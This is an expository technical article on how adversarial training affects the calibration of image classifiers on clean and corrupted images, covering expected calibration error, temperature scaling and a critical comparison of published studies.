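# Calibration of adversarially trained image classifiers on corrupted images

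## How are a classifier's confidence and its calibration measured?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. For a photograph of an animal, it might return 0.87 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.01 for fox. Many applications use only the top class, but its probability also matters, because a doctor reading a scan would treat a label that is 60% likely to be right differently from one that is 99% likely. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the classifier is right.

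Adversarial training teaches classifiers to resist attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to make the classifier fail. It also changes the classifier's predicted probabilities, which is why calibration researchers study it. Much of this research concerns corrupted images, which are ordinary test images with added noise, blur, fog or heavy compression that leave the correct label the same. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reported that adversarial training against very small changes can improve both accuracy and calibration on such images. Until then, the prevailing view was that adversarial training had no effect on how well classifiers handle corruptions, or made it worse. The significance of the calibration result depends heavily on how calibration is measured.

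### Logits and confidence

The last layer of the network outputs one real number per class. These numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K for K classes, can be negative and have no natural scale. The softmax function converts them to probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose there are three classes, with logits (4, 2, 0). Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.87. Adding 100 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Confidence rises when the logits move further apart.

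Training tends to move a classifier's confidence away from its accuracy. The usual training loss is log loss (also known as cross-entropy), which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A network that already labels almost every training image correctly can still reduce this loss by scaling up its logits, which raises its confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this to explain why a 110-layer ResNet, a common type of network, had an average confidence well above its accuracy on a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For LeNet, a much smaller and older network, the two nearly matched. Confidence above accuracy is called overconfidence, and confidence below accuracy is called underconfidence.

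### What calibrated means

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by a condition on the predicted class:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

If a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. Other authors call this condition top-label calibration, or confidence calibration, because it concerns only the predicted class. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) describes it as by far the most used notion of calibration for problems with many classes.

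Top-label calibration is a weak condition. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes two classifiers that both give 0.9 to "no creature" for the same image, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to a person and the other gives it to an animal. Top-label calibration does not distinguish between the two outputs, although a self-driving car might need to act differently on them. The paper also constructs a three-class classifier with six equally likely outputs, all at confidence 0.6. For example, one output is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) where the true probabilities are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Across the six outputs, the true probability of the predicted class is 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. These average exactly 0.6, so the classifier is top-label calibrated even though all six probability vectors are wrong. A classifier that gives every class the same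 probability on every image can also be top-label calibrated. Kireev and colleagues, like most of the field, nevertheless measure top-label calibration.

### Expected calibration error

Nobody can check the condition directly. Confidence is a continuous quantity, and in a finite test set hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. Expected calibration error (ECE) gets round this by pooling predictions with similar confidence. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into 15 bins of equal width, so that the first runs from 0 to 1/15 and the last from 14/15 to 1, and put each of the n test predictions into the bin that contains its confidence. For each bin Bₘ, let acc(Bₘ) be the fraction of its predictions that are correct and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. Then:

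ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|, summing over m = 1 to 15

Each bin counts in proportion to the number of predictions in it, so a large gap in a nearly empty bin adds very little.

Say a classifier labels 100 images. For 60 of them its confidence is 0.95, and 51 of those labels are correct, an accuracy of 0.85. For the other 40 its confidence is 0.65, and 24 are correct, an accuracy of 0.60. The first group falls in the fifteenth bin and the second in the tenth, and the other thirteen bins stay empty. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05:

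ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

Papers usually write this as 8%. For comparison, Guo and colleagues measured ECEs between 3.0% and 4.6% for five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Two networks on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%. All of these measurements used clean images, which come from the same source as the training images and have no corruption.

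Using 15 bins is a convention. Kireev and colleagues reused Guo's code with its default of 15 equal-width bins. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) also uses 15 bins but sets their edges so that each holds the same number of predictions. The two methods can give different values for the same predictions. With ten classes, for instance, confidence is never below 0.1, so the first equal-width bin is always empty. Small differences between papers therefore mean little. ECE has other weaknesses, but *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the most widely used measure.

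### A lower bound on ECE

There is a useful relation between ECE and two much simpler numbers, the accuracy on the whole test set and the mean confidence on it. Write cᵢ = 1 if prediction i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let pᵢ be its confidence. Within a bin, the number of predictions times the gap acc − conf is just the sum of cᵢ − pᵢ. So:

ECE = (1/n) · Σₘ |sum of (cᵢ − pᵢ) over bin m| ≥ (1/n) · |sum of (cᵢ − pᵢ) over all images| = |accuracy − mean confidence|

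The middle step is the triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The two sides are equal exactly when all bins with a nonzero gap err in the same direction.

In the example both bins are overconfident. Mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.83 and accuracy is 75/100, so the difference is 0.08, the same as the ECE. If 30 of the 40 less confident labels were correct instead, that bin would be underconfident by 0.10, and the ECE would rise to 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. Accuracy would be 0.81, only 0.02 below mean confidence, because the underconfidence in one bin would partly cancel the overconfidence in the other, whereas ECE counts both. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) proposes a signed score but splits it, because the same cancellation made the average of the signed gaps too small. *V-ECE* (2026) proves that calibration error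 is the sum of an overconfident part and an underconfident part. In the altered example those parts are 0.06 and 0.04, and their difference is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

Binning hides error in the same way. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that pooling predictions into a bin never raises the measured error, and lowers it unless the predictions in each bin all err in the same direction. With a single bin, the measured error is |accuracy − mean confidence|.

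A classifier's accuracy and ECE also bound its mean confidence, which must lie within one ECE of accuracy. With accuracy 0.75 and ECE 0.08, mean confidence must be between 0.67 and 0.83. The bound also holds for averages. If an experimenter computes ECE separately on many test sets, the mean ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, by the triangle inequality. This matters for corrupted images, where a single reported figure may average results from dozens of test sets.

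### Temperature scaling

Since stretched logits make a network overconfident, an obvious repair is to shrink them. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A larger T brings them closer together, and each approaches 1/K as T grows without limit. A T below 1 pushes them apart, and the top class's probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. They trace the idea back to David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated.

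Practitioners normally choose the T that gives the lowest average log loss on labelled images the network did not train on, keeping the network's parameters fixed. As an artificial example, suppose there are 100 such images, the network outputs logits (4, 2, 0) for all of them, and the correct class is the first for 67 images, the second for 24 and the third for 9.

| T | Probabilities | Confidence | Average log loss |
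|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Accuracy is 67% in every row. The best T is very close to 2, where confidence matches it.

Real images have varied logits and the match is rougher, but the best T is still easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro show that log loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum as long as the network misclassifies at least one held-out image. If it gets every image right, the loss keeps falling as T shrinks to zero, and the procedure will make the network more confident merely because the held-out set was too small to contain a mistake. At the minimum, the average log loss equals its expected value if the classifier's probabilities were the true ones. They also describe a variant that sets T so that mean confidence equals accuracy on the held-out images, which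 brings the lower bound on ECE to zero on those images.

Temperature scaling works well on clean images. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 4.6% to 0.83%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. They assume that the held-out images and the test images come from the same source, which is false when the held-out images are clean and the test images are corrupted. The method also adjusts only one number, T. Any T above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, and any T below 1 raises it, so no temperature can correct a classifier that is overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.65, as in the altered example above.

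### Adversarial training and its radii

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second optimisation inside the first:

min over θ of the average, over training images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

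The inner maximum is an attack, a search for the change δ to the pixels, no larger than ε, that most raises the current network's loss. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts θ to make the loss small even on these worst versions of the images. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. For each batch, it computes an attack, adds it to the images, and takes an ordinary training step with the original labels.

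No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so training has to approximate it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at the image or at a random point near it, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves back to the nearest permitted point. It then repeats the process from the new point, perhaps ten times. The method is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

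A faster alternative to PGD takes one step of full length ε. When the limit is on the largest pixel change, this is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and the attacked image is x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss). When the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the fast gradient method (FGM) moves a distance ε along the gradient. One-step training takes about twice the computation of standard training. It can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the one-step attack but not PGD. Kireev and colleagues used one-step attacks because they wanted small ε, where these attacks work about as well as PGD, and switched to ten PGD steps at their comparison points of 8/255 and 10/255.

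The size limit ε is called the perturbation radius, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. Values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so ε = 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it across many. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for attack-resistant classifiers, sets the radii at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

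Kireev and colleagues got their best accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with far smaller radii, 1/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.1 in ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so a change of ℓ2 length 0.1 spread evenly over them moves each value by less than half of 1/255.

### The corrupted test sets

The standard test images for corruption come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that imitate 15 kinds of damage, in four groups:

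- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each kind of corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of a test set. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich added variation within a kind, so that every fog cloud is different. ImageNet-C applies these corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, and CIFAR-10-C applies them to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, giving 750,000 images. Most papers leave out four further kinds, which include speckle noise and spatter. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, since the aim is to test a classifier on damage that is new to it.

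Kireev and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C and a subset of ImageNet containing every tenth class, 100 in all. They wanted to train a separate network for each of many radii, which would have taken too much computation with all thousand classes. ImageNet-100-C is the part of ImageNet-C that covers the same 100 classes. They averaged accuracy equally over the 15 corruption types and 5 severities.

Corruptions differ from adversarial attacks in two ways that matter for what adversarial training might do. A corruption such as snow doesn't depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker tailors each change to the particular classifier. Corruption robustness, as Hendrycks and Dietterich define it, is also an average accuracy over a set of corruptions, while adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst permitted change.

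Corruptions are also much larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues found that the typical CIFAR-10-C corruption has an ℓ2 length about ten times their training radius of 0.1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, has a length of about 2.8 over an image's 3,072 values. The min-max objective therefore covers almost none of the corrupted test images. Robustness within 0.1 guarantees nothing at a distance of 1 or 3, so if adversarial training helps there, it does so through a mechanism not specified in the objective.

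The calibration of standard classifiers, those trained on unaltered images with the usual loss, worsens as corruption increases. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) showed this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They tested 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities, and found that accuracy fell and ECE rose as the intensity increased.

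Hekler and colleagues tested six architectures on ImageNet-C. ECE rose steadily with severity for the three older ones but fell for the three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. The newer networks are underconfident on clean images (ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%), and corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six. This widens the gap between confidence and accuracy in a network that starts out overconfident, but at first narrows it in an underconfident one. An ECE that improves under fog and noise may therefore mean only that the classifier was underconfident on clean images.

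## Are adversarially trained classifiers calibrated on clean images?

The effect of corruption on a classifier's ECE depends on its calibration on clean images. Three studies of large collections of published networks appear to conflict on how adversarial training affects this calibration. Croce and colleagues found that the adversarially trained networks on their CIFAR-10 leaderboard had an average ECE about five times that of a standard network. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, reported that networks from the same leaderboard had an ECE less than a third that of standard networks. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 ImageNet networks and found a small rise in calibration error with adversarial training.

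| Study | Networks | Measure | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ leaderboard | ECE | 4% | 21% |
| Grabinski and colleagues | CIFAR-10, pairs with the same architecture | ECE | 67.4% | 18.9% |
| Hesse and colleagues | ImageNet, three pairs of ResNets | ECE | 27.2% | 8.8% |
| Hesse and colleagues | ImageNet, 11 mixed pairs | combined error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

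The two CIFAR-10 studies report similar ECEs for adversarially trained networks (21% and 18.9%) but very different ECEs for standard networks, 4% in one study and 67.4% in the other. On ImageNet, the answer also depends heavily on which standard networks the researchers chose for comparison.

### Underconfidence on CIFAR-10

The standard network in the leaderboard study is a WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with extra-wide layers. It labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has an ECE of 3.71%. The networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255 have an average ECE of 21%.

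An average ECE of 21% is possible only if many of the networks are underconfident, and it implies that most of the error is underconfidence. When every bin is overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so it cannot exceed 100% minus accuracy. The ℓ∞ networks available for download had accuracies between about 80% and 92%, so overconfidence alone could give an ECE of at most about 20% for the least accurate network and 8% for the most accurate.

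Croce and colleagues also fitted a temperature to each network by trying every value from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001, along with the reciprocal of each, and keeping the one with the lowest ECE. With only one number to fit, a search can minimize ECE directly instead of the usual log loss. The best temperature was below 1 for most of the ℓ∞ networks, which again indicates that they were underconfident. Rescaling removed much, but not all, of the calibration gap between them and the standard network. Croce and colleagues don't mention a separate set of images for fitting the temperature when they describe the search, so the rescaled ECEs may be slightly too low for every network.

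One network has an accuracy of 85.14% and an ECE of 70%. If it is underconfident throughout, its mean confidence is only about 15%, roughly a sixth of its accuracy. The minimum possible confidence with ten classes is 10%, so its ECE is close to the highest that underconfidence can produce at that accuracy.

Adversarial training doesn't explain all of that. The network uses hypersphere embedding, which normalises the features and weights of the last layer and so limits how far apart the logits can be. Grabinski and colleagues trained a standard network with the same architecture and found that it too had unusually low confidence in both right and wrong predictions. They saw the same pattern in a second pair, built from an ensemble of three pretrained ResNet-50 networks. The outlier doesn't explain the leaderboard average, however. The collection held 39 downloadable ℓ∞ networks for CIFAR-10,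 and if the average covers all of them, removing the 70% network only lowers it from 21% to about 20%.

Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks were also mostly underconfident, and mostly worse calibrated than the standard network both before and after rescaling. One exception was a ResNet-50 with 90.83% accuracy, which had an ECE of 1.41% before rescaling, against 3.71% for the standard network. The other was a network that had an ECE of 1.00% after rescaling, against 1.11% for the standard network, a difference too small to mean much.

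The ℓ2 attacks are also milder than the ℓ∞ ones. An attack that changes every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the leaderboard's ℓ2 radius. So the exceptions may be due more to the weaker perturbations than to the choice of norm. But two networks out of 17 are too few to tell, especially since other networks on the ℓ2 leaderboard were worse calibrated than the standard one.

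Three robust networks were overconfident, one in the ℓ∞ collection and two in the ℓ2 collection. All three were trained with methods that maximise the margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. Every other method in these collections uses perturbations within a fixed radius. It seems that a network can resist attacks without becoming underconfident, and that the fixed radius is related to the low confidence.

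### The 67% figure for standard networks

Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 adversarially trained networks from the ℓ∞ leaderboards and paired each with a standard network of the same architecture, trained without attacks. There are 49 pairs on CIFAR-10, 17 on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes) and five on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 they report a mean ECE of 0.6736 for the standard networks and 0.1894 for the adversarially trained ones, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.15 across networks.

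The reported figure for standard networks cannot be an ordinary ECE. If a classifier is overconfident throughout, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate. The standard networks have a mean accuracy of about 92% over the 49 pairs, so their average ECE could be at most about 8%. The reported figure is more than eight times that limit.

Could underconfidence make up the difference? By the triangle inequality, a network's ECE is at most

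(share wrong) × (mean confidence when wrong) + (share right) × (1 − mean confidence when right)

Suppose the standard networks were 100% confident in every wrong prediction, the most extreme case. With 92.2% of predictions right, an average ECE of 67.4% would then require

0.078 + 0.922 × (1 − mean confidence when right) ≥ 0.674

which means a mean confidence of at most 35% in correct predictions. But the same paper reports that standard networks are highly confident in nearly all their predictions, correct ones included, and attributes their poor calibration to overconfidence. The table and the paper's account of the networks cannot both be right, if the table shows ECE as usually defined.

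The paper's definition allows another reading, because it covers a family of errors that raise each gap between confidence and accuracy to the power p, average the results, and take the p-th root. Ordinary ECE has p = 1, and the paper does not state which p its table uses. With p = 2, the ceiling on the average rises only to about 28%, which is still far too low. With p infinite, the error is the largest gap at any confidence level, and a nearly empty bin could easily have a gap of 67 points. But that reading fails for the robust networks, because the largest gap can't be smaller than the average gap, and the leaderboard study found an average gap of 21% in largely the same networks, which is above 18.9%.

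The numbers may also be mislabelled. An earlier workshop version has no ECE table in its main text. In it, Grabinski and colleagues wrote that robust models have a "significantly lower overconfidence", where the later version has "significantly lower ECE". They define overconfidence as the mean confidence in wrong predictions, and 67% would be plausible for a standard network. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so even wrong predictions have a confidence of at least 10%, and an average of 18.9% for the robust networks would be very low. No single definition fits both numbers well, so the 67.4% remains unexplained and shouldn't count as evidence that adversarial training improves ECE.

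The evidence that adversarially trained networks are better calibrated on clean images is much weaker for CIFAR-100. The mean ECE was 30.8% for the standard networks and 29.6% for the robust ones, a negligible difference compared with the spread between networks. The standard networks average about 73% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so overconfidence could produce a mean ECE of at most about 27%, slightly below the reported 30.8%. Grabinski and colleagues are also more cautious in the text than their CIFAR-10 table suggests. They say that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated than standard ones, especially on clean data, but are consistently less overconfident.

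This second claim can be true of badly calibrated networks, because overconfidence in the paper's sense is the mean confidence in wrong predictions, not the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy. For example, a classifier that makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated, but its overconfidence in this sense is 0.8. Reducing every confidence to 0.5 without changing the predicted labels lowers the overconfidence to 0.5 but raises the ECE from 0 to 30%.

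The definition is exactly linked to calibration. Mean confidence minus accuracy equals the mean confidence in wrong predictions times their share of all predictions, minus the mean of (1 − confidence) over correct predictions times their share. The absolute value of this difference is the lower bound on ECE. A classifier can lower the first product while the second grows faster. The leaderboard figures suggest that this happened to most networks trained at 8/255, with confidence falling in both correct and wrong predictions until its mean was far below accuracy.

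The paired networks also differ in more than adversarial training. Grabinski and colleagues trained every standard CIFAR network with the same 125-epoch recipe and no external data, even when its robust partner had used external data. Nineteen of the 49 standard networks on CIFAR-10 had accuracy below 90%. One standard WideResNet-70-16 reached 87.91%, while robust networks with the same architecture reached up to 92.23%. Adversarial training at this radius normally lowers accuracy on clean images, so a robust network that beats its standard partner by four points suggests that the recipe or the lack of external data limited the standard one's accuracy. The same factors probably explain some of the difference in confidence between such partners.

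### How the comparison networks decide the answer on ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues assessed 326 published networks on nine properties, among them accuracy, robustness to attack and calibration. For calibration they combined two errors by taking the geometric mean, the square root of their product:

combined error = √(ECE × ACE)

The adaptive calibration error (ACE) covers the probabilities of all classes, while ECE covers only the top one. For each class, the test images are sorted by the probability the network gives to that class and divided into 15 groups of equal size. ACE is the average gap, over all groups and classes, between the average probability in a group and the fraction of its images that belong to the class.

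ACE cannot exceed 0.002 on ImageNet, however poorly calibrated the network is. In any group, the gap is at most the average probability plus the true fraction. Averaged over groups and classes, each of these equals 1/1,000, because there are 1,000 classes and the probabilities for an image add up to 1. The combined error is the geometric mean of ECE and ACE, so an ECE of 5% with an ACE of 0.0006 gives about 0.0055. A combined error that looks negligible can therefore correspond to an ordinary amount of miscalibration. Doubling the ECE while ACE stays the same raises the combined error by only 41%.

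Hesse and colleagues compared 11 adversarially trained networks with standard networks of matching architecture. The average combined error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068, which would correspond to an ECE about one and a half times as large if ACE did not change. Their table marks the rise with one star (p < 0.2) rather than two (p < 0.1), so the p-value is between 0.1 and 0.2. The main text calls the result a trend, which is the most the evidence supports, but an appendix says that adversarial training impairs calibration. By comparison, the fall in accuracy from 82% to 74% was significant at the 0.05 level.

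They also tried to reproduce the earlier result with similar networks. For a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet-50-2, the mean ECE was 27.22% for the standard versions and 8.76% for the adversarially trained ones. They conclude that the earlier finding holds for ResNets but reverses across a wider range of networks.

That explanation is only partly convincing, because the networks and the calibration measure both changed. The reproduction uses plain ECE and the comparison of 11 pairs uses the combined error, so a reader cannot tell how much of the reversal comes from the networks.

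The mean ECE of 27.22% for the standard networks is odd. Grabinski and colleagues list accuracies of 69.74%, 80.37% and 81.45% for standard networks with these three architectures. At such accuracies, overconfidence could produce a mean ECE of at most 23%, so at least one of the standard networks was probably underconfident. A second comparison in the same appendix, which tests longer training, suggests that the Wide ResNet was. There, Hesse and colleagues report a mean ECE of 3.96% for standard ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. Those five ECEs add up to 19.8 points, so the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 together contribute at most that much. The ECEs of the three standard networks in the reproduction add up to 81.7 points. If both comparisons used the same trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the Wide ResNet had an ECE of at least 61.9%, which only severe underconfidence could produce.

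Perhaps the copies were different. The adversarially trained networks' calibration error of 8.76% is much lower than the 27.22% average for standard ResNets but more than twice the 3.96% average. The 3.96% figure is much closer to other measurements of standard ResNets, such as the 5.48% that Guo and colleagues found for a 152-layer one. A typical standard ResNet may therefore be better calibrated on clean ImageNet images than its adversarially trained counterpart, though none of these studies made exactly that comparison with matched copies.

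The effect of adversarial training on ECE depends heavily on the network's initial calibration. Suppose adversarial training lowers mean confidence relative to accuracy by 10 percentage points, and each network's bins are either all overconfident or all underconfident. A standard network that was 8 points overconfident becomes 2 points underconfident, and its ECE falls from 8% to 2%. A network that was 5 points underconfident becomes 15 points underconfident, and its ECE rises from 5% to 15%. In general, ECE improves only if the shift is less than twice the initial overconfidence.

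On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, calibration shifts by roughly 25 points, from about 4 points overconfident to 21 points underconfident. A shift that large helps only if the standard network starts more than 12 points overconfident. A network with 95% accuracy can't be more than 5 points overconfident, so at those radii, adversarial training will nearly always worsen ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images.

The mix of ImageNet networks matters for the same reason. Six of the 11 pairs are versions of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, three are transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, and only two are ResNets. If the standard ConvNeXts in these pairs were underconfident on clean images, like the one Hekler and colleagues tested, any further loss of confidence would have worsened their calibration, whereas it could have improved the calibration of an older,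 overconfident ResNet. The 11 pairs also contain fewer than 11 independent baselines, because the standard ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L each appear twice.

Hesse and colleagues found no statistically significant rank correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error across all 326 networks. This is weak evidence about adversarial training, because most of the networks were trained without it. A network can also rank high on the study's robustness score, which combines accuracy under FGSM and ten-step PGD, both relative to clean accuracy, without resisting stronger attacks. Standard networks trained for 600 epochs with a modern recipe of data augmentation and a different loss scored 0.47, close to the 0.52 of the adversarially trained networks. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks, the 600-epoch networks scored only 0.05, and the adversarially trained ones 0.68. The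 calibration of such standard networks therefore reveals little about what adversarial training does.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks. Hesse and colleagues also give results for five newer networks trained adversarially on ImageNet, three of them transformers:

| Network | Accuracy | Combined error |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (transformer) | 73% | 0.0081 |
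| ViT-B (transformer) | 77% | 0.0072 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 77% | 0.0083 |
| ConvNeXt-B, first version | 77% | 0.0075 |
| ConvNeXt-B, second version | 76% | 0.0069 |

All five are above the standard networks' average of 0.0056. They also appear to be among the 11 adversarially trained networks in the paired comparison, which average 0.0068. If so, the other six average about 0.0061, and the newer networks in the table, especially the transformers, account for much of the rise. Because ACE is at most 0.002, the ECE is at least the square of the combined error divided by 0.002. This gives lower bounds of 2.6% to 3.4% for the ECE of the three transformers, and the true values could be well above that. The combined error also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether these networks are underconfident, as most of the CIFAR-10 networks are.

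Vision-language models, of which CLIP is the best known, learn from images paired with text and classify a picture by finding the class name whose representation is closest to it. In a non-adversarial comparison, 24 of them had an average combined error of 0.0337, against 0.0044 for standard networks with the same image backbone. By the same bound, their average ECE must be at least 57%. Their accuracy is about 74%, so overconfidence could explain no more than about 26 points, and most of the error must be underconfidence. The combined error varies a lot within the group, and the large version of CLIP scored 0.0110, about a third of the average.

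None of the 11 pairs includes a vision-language model, so they don't show how adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on attacked images, affects CLIP's calibration. If it lowers confidence, as it does in most CIFAR-10 networks, it would probably worsen the ECE of a model already this underconfident. Whether CLIP starts out underconfident may depend on how the researchers turn its similarity scores into probabilities. Similarities between normalised vectors have a narrow range, so the temperature that multiplies them largely determines the confidence.

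## Why does training on attacks change a classifier's confidence?

Most of the attack-resistant CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard were underconfident on clean images. This is probably because training fits a network's confidence to the images it trains on, and adversarial training uses attacked images, which the network misclassifies more often than clean ones. If the network's confidence matches its accuracy on attacked images, it will be underconfident on clean ones. A classifier with a single input, though far simpler than any real network, illustrates this exactly.

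### A classifier with one feature

Suppose two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and the classifier receives one number x. Within each class, x has a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ². Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of the positive class:

log [P(y = +1 | x) / P(y = −1 | x)] = [(x + μ)² − (x − μ)²] / 2σ² = 2μx/σ²

Let the classifier's log-odds be wx, with a positive slope w. It predicts the positive class whenever x is above zero, and its confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−w|x|)). The slope therefore does not affect the predicted class, but it controls how fast confidence rises with distance from the boundary at zero. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so standard training with unlimited data gives w = 2μ/σ².

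Now let an attacker move x by at most ε. The most damaging move is always a full step of ε towards the other class, which shifts each class mean from yμ to y(μ − ε) and leaves the variance unchanged. The attacked data have the same form as the clean data, with μ − ε in place of μ, so adversarial training gives

w = 2(μ − ε)/σ²

This holds for ε below μ. At larger radii the best slope is zero, so the classifier gives both classes a probability of one half on every input.

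With μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the standard slope is 2 and the adversarial slope is 1. Both classifiers label 84.1% of clean inputs correctly, because both put the boundary at zero. The standard classifier has an ECE of 0 on these inputs. The adversarially trained one has a mean confidence of 73.5% and is underconfident at every confidence level, so its ECE equals the gap between its accuracy and mean confidence, 10.6%. On attacked inputs it is perfectly calibrated, with accuracy and mean confidence both at 69.1%.

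Temperature scaling repairs the clean calibration completely. Dividing the log-odds by T = (μ − ε)/μ, here 0.5, restores the slope of 2.

### Corrupting the feature

Added noise raises the variance of x and leaves the class means alone. If the variance doubles, the true slope falls from 2 to 1, which is exactly the slope that adversarial training produced. The adversarially trained classifier is now perfectly calibrated, and the standard one is overconfident, with an accuracy of 76.0%, a mean confidence of 85.9% and an ECE of 9.9%. Other corruptions give other results:

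| Test data | Accuracy | True slope | ECE, standard | ECE, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, variance 1 | 84.1% | 2 | 0% | 10.6%, underconfident |
| Noise, variance 1.5 | 79.3% | 1.33 | 5.7%, overconfident | 4.5%, underconfident |
| Noise, variance 2 | 76.0% | 1 | 9.9%, overconfident | 0% |
| Noise, variance 4 | 69.1% | 0.5 | 19.3%, overconfident | 10.5%, overconfident |
| x multiplied by 0.5 | 84.1% | 4 | 10.6%, underconfident | 20.5%, underconfident |

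Averaged over the three noise levels, the ECE is 11.6% for the standard classifier and 5.0% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained classifier is perfectly calibrated at variance 2 only because of the chosen radius. It is calibrated when noise multiplies the variance by μ/(μ − ε), so a radius of 0.1 would suit a variance of only 1.11. The last row crudely simulates lost contrast by shrinking the differences between classes and the variation within them by the same factor. This leaves accuracy unchanged and means that any lowering of confidence worsens calibration.

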